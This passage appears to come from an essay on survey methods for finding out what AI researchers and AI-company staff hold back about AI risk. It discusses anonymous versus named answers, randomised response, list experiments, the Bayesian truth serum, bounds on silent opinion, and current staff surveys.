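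Some employees who leave keep quiet about their worries too. A researcher who is moving to a rival company or hopes to return has reason to post a friendly goodbye. Coxon was leaving the industry, according to HCAMag's *Anthropic researcher quits, warning AI could 'kill us all'* (2026), so he had less need of another AI company's goodwill.

Pessimism can also be a reason to stay. According to Coxon, people at Anthropic understand the danger and keep building because they think no competitor would be as careful. Employees who reason this way don't write farewell posts, though they may be more frightened than some who resign.

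## How to find out what experts hold back

Employees who stay at an AI company even though its work frightens them seldom say so in public. Finding out how many there are requires asking them in a way that makes it safe to answer frankly. Political scientists and psychologists have developed several ways to do this for other sensitive subjects, such as racism, opinions of dictators and scientific misconduct, but few people have tried any of them on AI researchers.

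### Naming half the respondents

The most direct test of shading is to ask everyone the same question and randomly assign them to answer either anonymously or under their own names. Suppose 400 AI researchers agree to say whether they think the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 10%. The organisers tell a random half that their answers will be published with their names, and promise the other half anonymity. If 38% of the anonymous group say yes but only 30% of the named group do, people are probably giving milder answers under their own names. Bensinger's comparison was much weaker, because his anonymous and signed estimates came from different people answering different questions.

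An eight-point gap could still be due to chance. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error on the gap is about nine points, and with 1,000 in each it would be about four.

The timing of the random assignment also matters. If the organisers assign people after they have agreed to take part, the gap measures shading alone, but anyone unwilling to risk being named will already have declined. If they assign people before sending the invitations, nervous pessimists can ignore the named version, so the gap combines shading with selection. Running the experiment both ways would show roughly how much each contributes. Either way, the organisers must actually publish the names, because a bluff would make people doubt the next survey's promises.

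If the named group gives milder answers than the anonymous group, that would support the view that published judgments understate concern. If it gives more alarmed answers, that would support the view that pessimism is the easier opinion to voice. If the groups don't differ, either few people were altering their answers or the anonymous group didn't trust the promise of anonymity.

To test whether readers can allow for what experts hold back, the organisers could also show journalists and policy analysts only the named answers and ask them to guess the anonymous ones. Accurate guesses would be evidence that they can, whether the anonymous answers were more or less pessimistic than the named ones. The same test works with any method that compares an exposed answer with a protected one.

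### Letting a coin answer

Randomised response is a survey method for people who don't trust promises of anonymity. When a company asks an engineer whether its next model is dangerous, she first tosses a coin where nobody else can see it. She says yes if it lands heads, whatever she thinks, and tells the truth if it lands tails. A manager who sees her "yes" can't tell whether she meant it.

The organisers can still work out the total. Of 100 staff, about 50 get heads and say yes. If 60 say yes altogether, the other ten must come from the 50 who got tails, so about 20% of staff think the model is dangerous. In general, if *y* is the share who say yes,

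true share = 2*y* − 1

This protection makes the result much less precise. For a figure of 60% from 100 people, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) is about five points. Doubling *y* doubles the error to about ten points, so the true share could easily be anything from almost zero to 40%. If the same 100 people had answered a direct question honestly, the standard error would have been four points, and the coin method needs 600 people to match that.

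Many teams at AI companies have fewer than 600 people. Even if all 100 people at a company take part, the standard error is about nine percentage points, because the coin flips may not split evenly between heads and tails. With 16 people, the number Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6, it would be about 24 points.

The method also fails if people don't follow the coin toss. An engineer who is sure the model is safe may hate calling it dangerous, and "no" is the only answer that completely clears her of suspicion. If 80 of the 100 staff think the model is safe, about 40 of them get heads. If just ten of those 40 say no anyway, the total falls from 60 yeses to 50, and the formula puts the share who think the model is dangerous at zero instead of 20%. Organisers can check for this by using the same method to ask a second question for which they already know the true total, such as whether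 each person joined in the past year.

A comparison group should answer the question directly. If the estimate of concern is higher with the coin than with direct questioning, staff have been hiding their concern. If it is lower, and staff disobeying the coin's instructions can't explain the difference, some have been exaggerating. At a safety organisation, where optimism may be the awkward opinion, it would make more sense to ask staff whether people exaggerate the danger, because the coin would then protect optimists.

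### Hiding an opinion in a list

In a list experiment, respondents say how many items on a list apply to them, but not which ones. A random half see a list with one extra, sensitive item. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share of people to whom that item applies. A well-known American experiment listed things that might make people angry, such as a higher tax on gasoline. Southerners who saw the short list picked 1.95 items on average. Those whose list also included a black family moving in next door picked 2.37, which implies that the extra item would anger 42% of Southerners.

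Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used the method in *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2015) to find out whether Russians were lying to pollsters about their president. In January 2015, people who saw a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average, and people whose list also included Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference put Putin's support at 81%, close to the 86% who said they supported him when asked directly, so most of his popularity seemed genuine.

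The researchers repeated the exercise several times between 2020 and 2022, as repression grew. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports gaps of 9 to 29 points, which look like evidence of widespread fear. But the researchers had also tested politicians about whom Russians had little reason to lie, including the Cuban leader Fidel Castro.

| Politician and date | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from a list |
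|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40% or 44%, depending on the list |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% |

It is hard to believe that so many Russians were pretending to admire Castro. Frye and colleagues think people tend to undercount when a list gets longer, an effect they call artificial deflation. They think Putin was probably about as popular as he appeared in the polls, though they can't rule out that some respondents lied. They write that without the Castro test they might have made "very strong – and potentially very wrong – claims".

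*Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports a larger gap. Over 90% of people said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support at only 50% to 70%. The paper concludes that citizens hide their opposition for fear of repression. They may well do so, but the Russian results for Castro suggest that deflation could account for part of the gap.

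In a survey of AI staff, the effect of deflation would depend on the wording of the extra item. Undercounting makes concern look rarer than it is if the item is "I think our next model is dangerous", but makes it look as if people have been hiding their concern if the item is "I think our next model is safe". Organisers should therefore run both versions, along with a harmless item to measure the deflation. If the "dangerous" version still showed more concern than a direct question, that would be strong evidence that staff understate their fears, because deflation lowers the list's estimate. Likewise, if the list showed more people thinking the model safe than said so directly, that would suggest optimists are holding back their views.

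Small companies are again a problem. The Russian surveys had about 1,600 respondents each, and their list estimates still had margins of error of around ten percentage points either way. With 100 staff, the margin would be about 40 points. A list also gives no privacy to an engineer to whom every item applies, because her count reveals that the sensitive item is one of them.

### Asking what colleagues think

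Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score reward honesty, but only once someone knows what happened. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, who studies decision-making at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a rule that needs no outcome and is known as the Bayesian truth serum. Each respondent gives her own answer and predicts how everyone else will answer. She earns some points for accurate predictions. The rest depend on whether her own answer turns out to be more common than people predicted:

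score = log(actual share / predicted share)

The predicted share is a type of average of everyone's predictions. Suppose 30% of engineers say a model is dangerous, and the average prediction was 20%. Each engineer who said it was dangerous scores log(30/20), or about 0.41. Those who said it was safe score log(70/80), or about −0.13, because their answer was less common than predicted.

Answering honestly is the best strategy because people treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think. A worried engineer takes her worry as a sign that the evidence is worrying, so she expects the number of worried colleagues to be higher than the average prediction. She therefore thinks her real answer is the most likely to be more common than predicted. This reasoning works only if she expects her colleagues to answer honestly too.

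Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec tried the method on psychologists in a 2012 study. They emailed 5,964 academics at major US universities, and 2,155 responded to an anonymous survey about ten questionable research practices. One group was told that the researchers would give more to a charity of the respondent's choice if the scoring system rated the answers as more truthful. The other group was told only that the researchers would make a donation.

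| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out some of a study's measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

The incentive tended to produce the largest proportional increases in admissions for the practices that psychologists found hardest to defend. Only the second and third increases in the table were statistically significant by the study's strict standard. The increases still suggest that anonymity doesn't make everyone frank, so the anonymised surveys of AI researchers should be read with caution. But an engineer probably has less reason to hide a fear of AI than a psychologist has to hide misconduct.

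The psychologists also estimated how many colleagues had used each practice and how many of those would admit it. The second estimate is a guess at a speaking rate, so dividing the share who admitted a practice by it gives another figure for how common the practice is, much like the correction for the company of 100 staff. John, Loewenstein and Prelec combined this figure with the share who admitted the practice and the psychologists' direct estimate of how common it was. For falsifying data, the combined estimate was 9%, over five times the share who had admitted it. Its accuracy depends on how well psychologists can guess their colleagues' behavior.

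Later studies of the same practices got very different results. A survey of German psychologists that reworded the questions found that fewer than 10% had left out measures, while an Italian study closer to the original found 47.9%. An incentive to be honest can't correct for differences in how people understand a question.

Nobody seems to have used the truth serum to ask AI researchers about risk, but one survey asked them to predict each other's opinions. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 327 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. They often misjudged their colleagues' opinions. On average, they predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did.

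Some of the mistakes seem to result from critics keeping quiet. Two-thirds of respondents thought most research in the field was of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than they had predicted. But respondents also underestimated, by more than 15 points, the share of colleagues who thought the field had been good for the world, which was 89%. Michael and colleagues suggest that pessimists may be overrepresented in public debate. Pessimism about the quality of research may therefore be harder to voice than pessimism about its effects on society. People who view the field's effects favourably can still fear AI, since almost a quarter of respondents both expected the field's future impact to be good and thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

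These results suggest that readers can't easily correct for what experts leave unsaid. The respondents had inside knowledge of the field, but their predictions were off by around 20 points on average, partly because they had to choose between bands 20 points wide. Those who felt completely confident were no more accurate than the rest.

A similar survey could ask company staff whether they think the next model is dangerous and how many of their colleagues do. If their guesses were too low, concerned staff had probably kept quiet even with each other. If the guesses were too high, concerned staff had probably been more vocal than their numbers justified. Accurate guesses would suggest either that staff can infer views their colleagues don't voice or that few colleagues are keeping quiet. Offering Prelec's incentive to a random half of respondents would also test whether people shade their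 survey answers, since honest answers would then pay better than cautious or fashionable ones.

### How much 60 silent people can change

Even if nobody can run an experiment, researchers can calculate how misleading the visible opinions could be. In the company of 100 staff, outsiders hear from 10 people who are concerned and 30 who are not, while 60 stay silent. The true share of concerned staff is 10% if none of the silent people are concerned and 70% if all of them are. Provided that everyone has an opinion and those who spoke were honest, the share must lie between these limits, called bounds.

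A range of 60 points isn't much use, but an assumption about who speaks can narrow it. As before, the true odds are the apparent odds, here 10 to 30, divided by *a* / *b*, the ratio of the concerned staff's speaking rate to the others'. If concerned staff are half as likely to speak as the others, the true odds are 2 to 3, so 40% of staff are concerned.

| Assumption about the concerned staff | True share concerned |
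|---|---|
| None | 10% to 70% |
| They speak no more readily than the others | 25% to 70% |
| They speak at between a third of the others' rate and the same rate | 25% to 50% |
| They speak at between half and twice the others' rate | 14% to 40% |
| They speak at between the same rate and twice the others' rate | 14% to 25% |

The dispute over silence is largely about which row to choose. People who think published judgments understate concern believe *a* / *b* is below one, while people who think pessimism is easier to voice than optimism believe it is above one. Those who trust readers to correct for silence believe readers roughly know the ratio. The bounds alone can't settle the dispute, because the widest range always includes the share among those who speak, here 25%.

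Anyone who publishes a narrower range should therefore also publish the assumption behind it. Two analysts who heard from the same 40 experts could report "25% to 50%" and "14% to 25%" under different assumptions, and a reader who saw only the ranges would think the analysts had different evidence. A reader who knows the assumption can replace it with her own, or with a ratio from an experiment that compares named and anonymous invitations.

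Frye and colleagues did this in Russia. About a third of the people whose list included Putin and three past leaders said they supported exactly one of the four. If all of them supported nobody and had answered "one" out of fear, the estimate of Putin's support would drop from 79% to 47%. The researchers published this worst case but found it implausible, partly because it would mean that nobody supported Putin without also supporting Stalin, Brezhnev or Yeltsin.

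Bounds allow for experts who don't answer, but they can be wrong if those who do answer understate their worry. If ten of the 30 engineers who said they were unconcerned were hiding their worry, the upper limit on the share who are worried would rise from 70% to 80%.

### Surveys of AI company staff

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has designed a survey for AI company employees, whom other surveys mostly miss. Any employee of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI or xAI can take it. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how their companies evaluate concerns and where staff can report them. AIWI developed the survey with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and plans to publish a report. No results seem to be public yet.

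Respondents can skip any question, including the one about their employer, and AIWI advises them not to use a work device. To keep out impostors, it asks trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer and looks for contradictory answers. It also monitors data about how people complete the survey, although it promises "no metadata collection" on the same web page. A nervous engineer who notices this might not complete the survey.

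AIWI says it won't rank the companies, so staff have less reason to protect or punish an employer. But people with a grievance are probably more likely to answer a whistleblowing group's survey. The topics it lists are also all about raising concerns. If most respondents said that fear stopped them from raising concerns, that would support the view that concern is understated, but readers wouldn't know how many had also kept quiet about thinking their colleagues too anxious. Asking about both could reveal evidence that concern is overstated. Asking staff to guess each other's answers would test whether any of them can correct for what their colleagues don't say.

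A poll by Movchan Agency has the same gap. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of AI workers polled said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% cited fear of losing equity. But the question covered concerns about accuracy and capability as well as safety, so the 82% includes anyone who once kept quiet about an exaggerated product demonstration. It also includes people who kept quiet once but spoke up many other times.

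The 82% figure may also not be unusual. *"Prestige Tax"* (James-Hartree, 2026) cites a 2003 study in which 85% of employees had withheld important information from their supervisors for fear of social consequences. If the two figures are comparable, AI workers are no more likely to hold back than other employees.

James-Hartree was recruiting for a different anonymous survey, of junior staff at AI safety organisations such as METR and Redwood Research. It aims to find out what they withhold, from basic questions to technical disagreements, and why. If pessimism is easier to voice than optimism anywhere, it should be at these organisations. Many reports of hidden doubts about the risk would support that view, while reports of hidden alarm would count against it. However, the invitation calls silence at work "a systemic failure mode", which may encourage staff to report more of it than they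 otherwise would.
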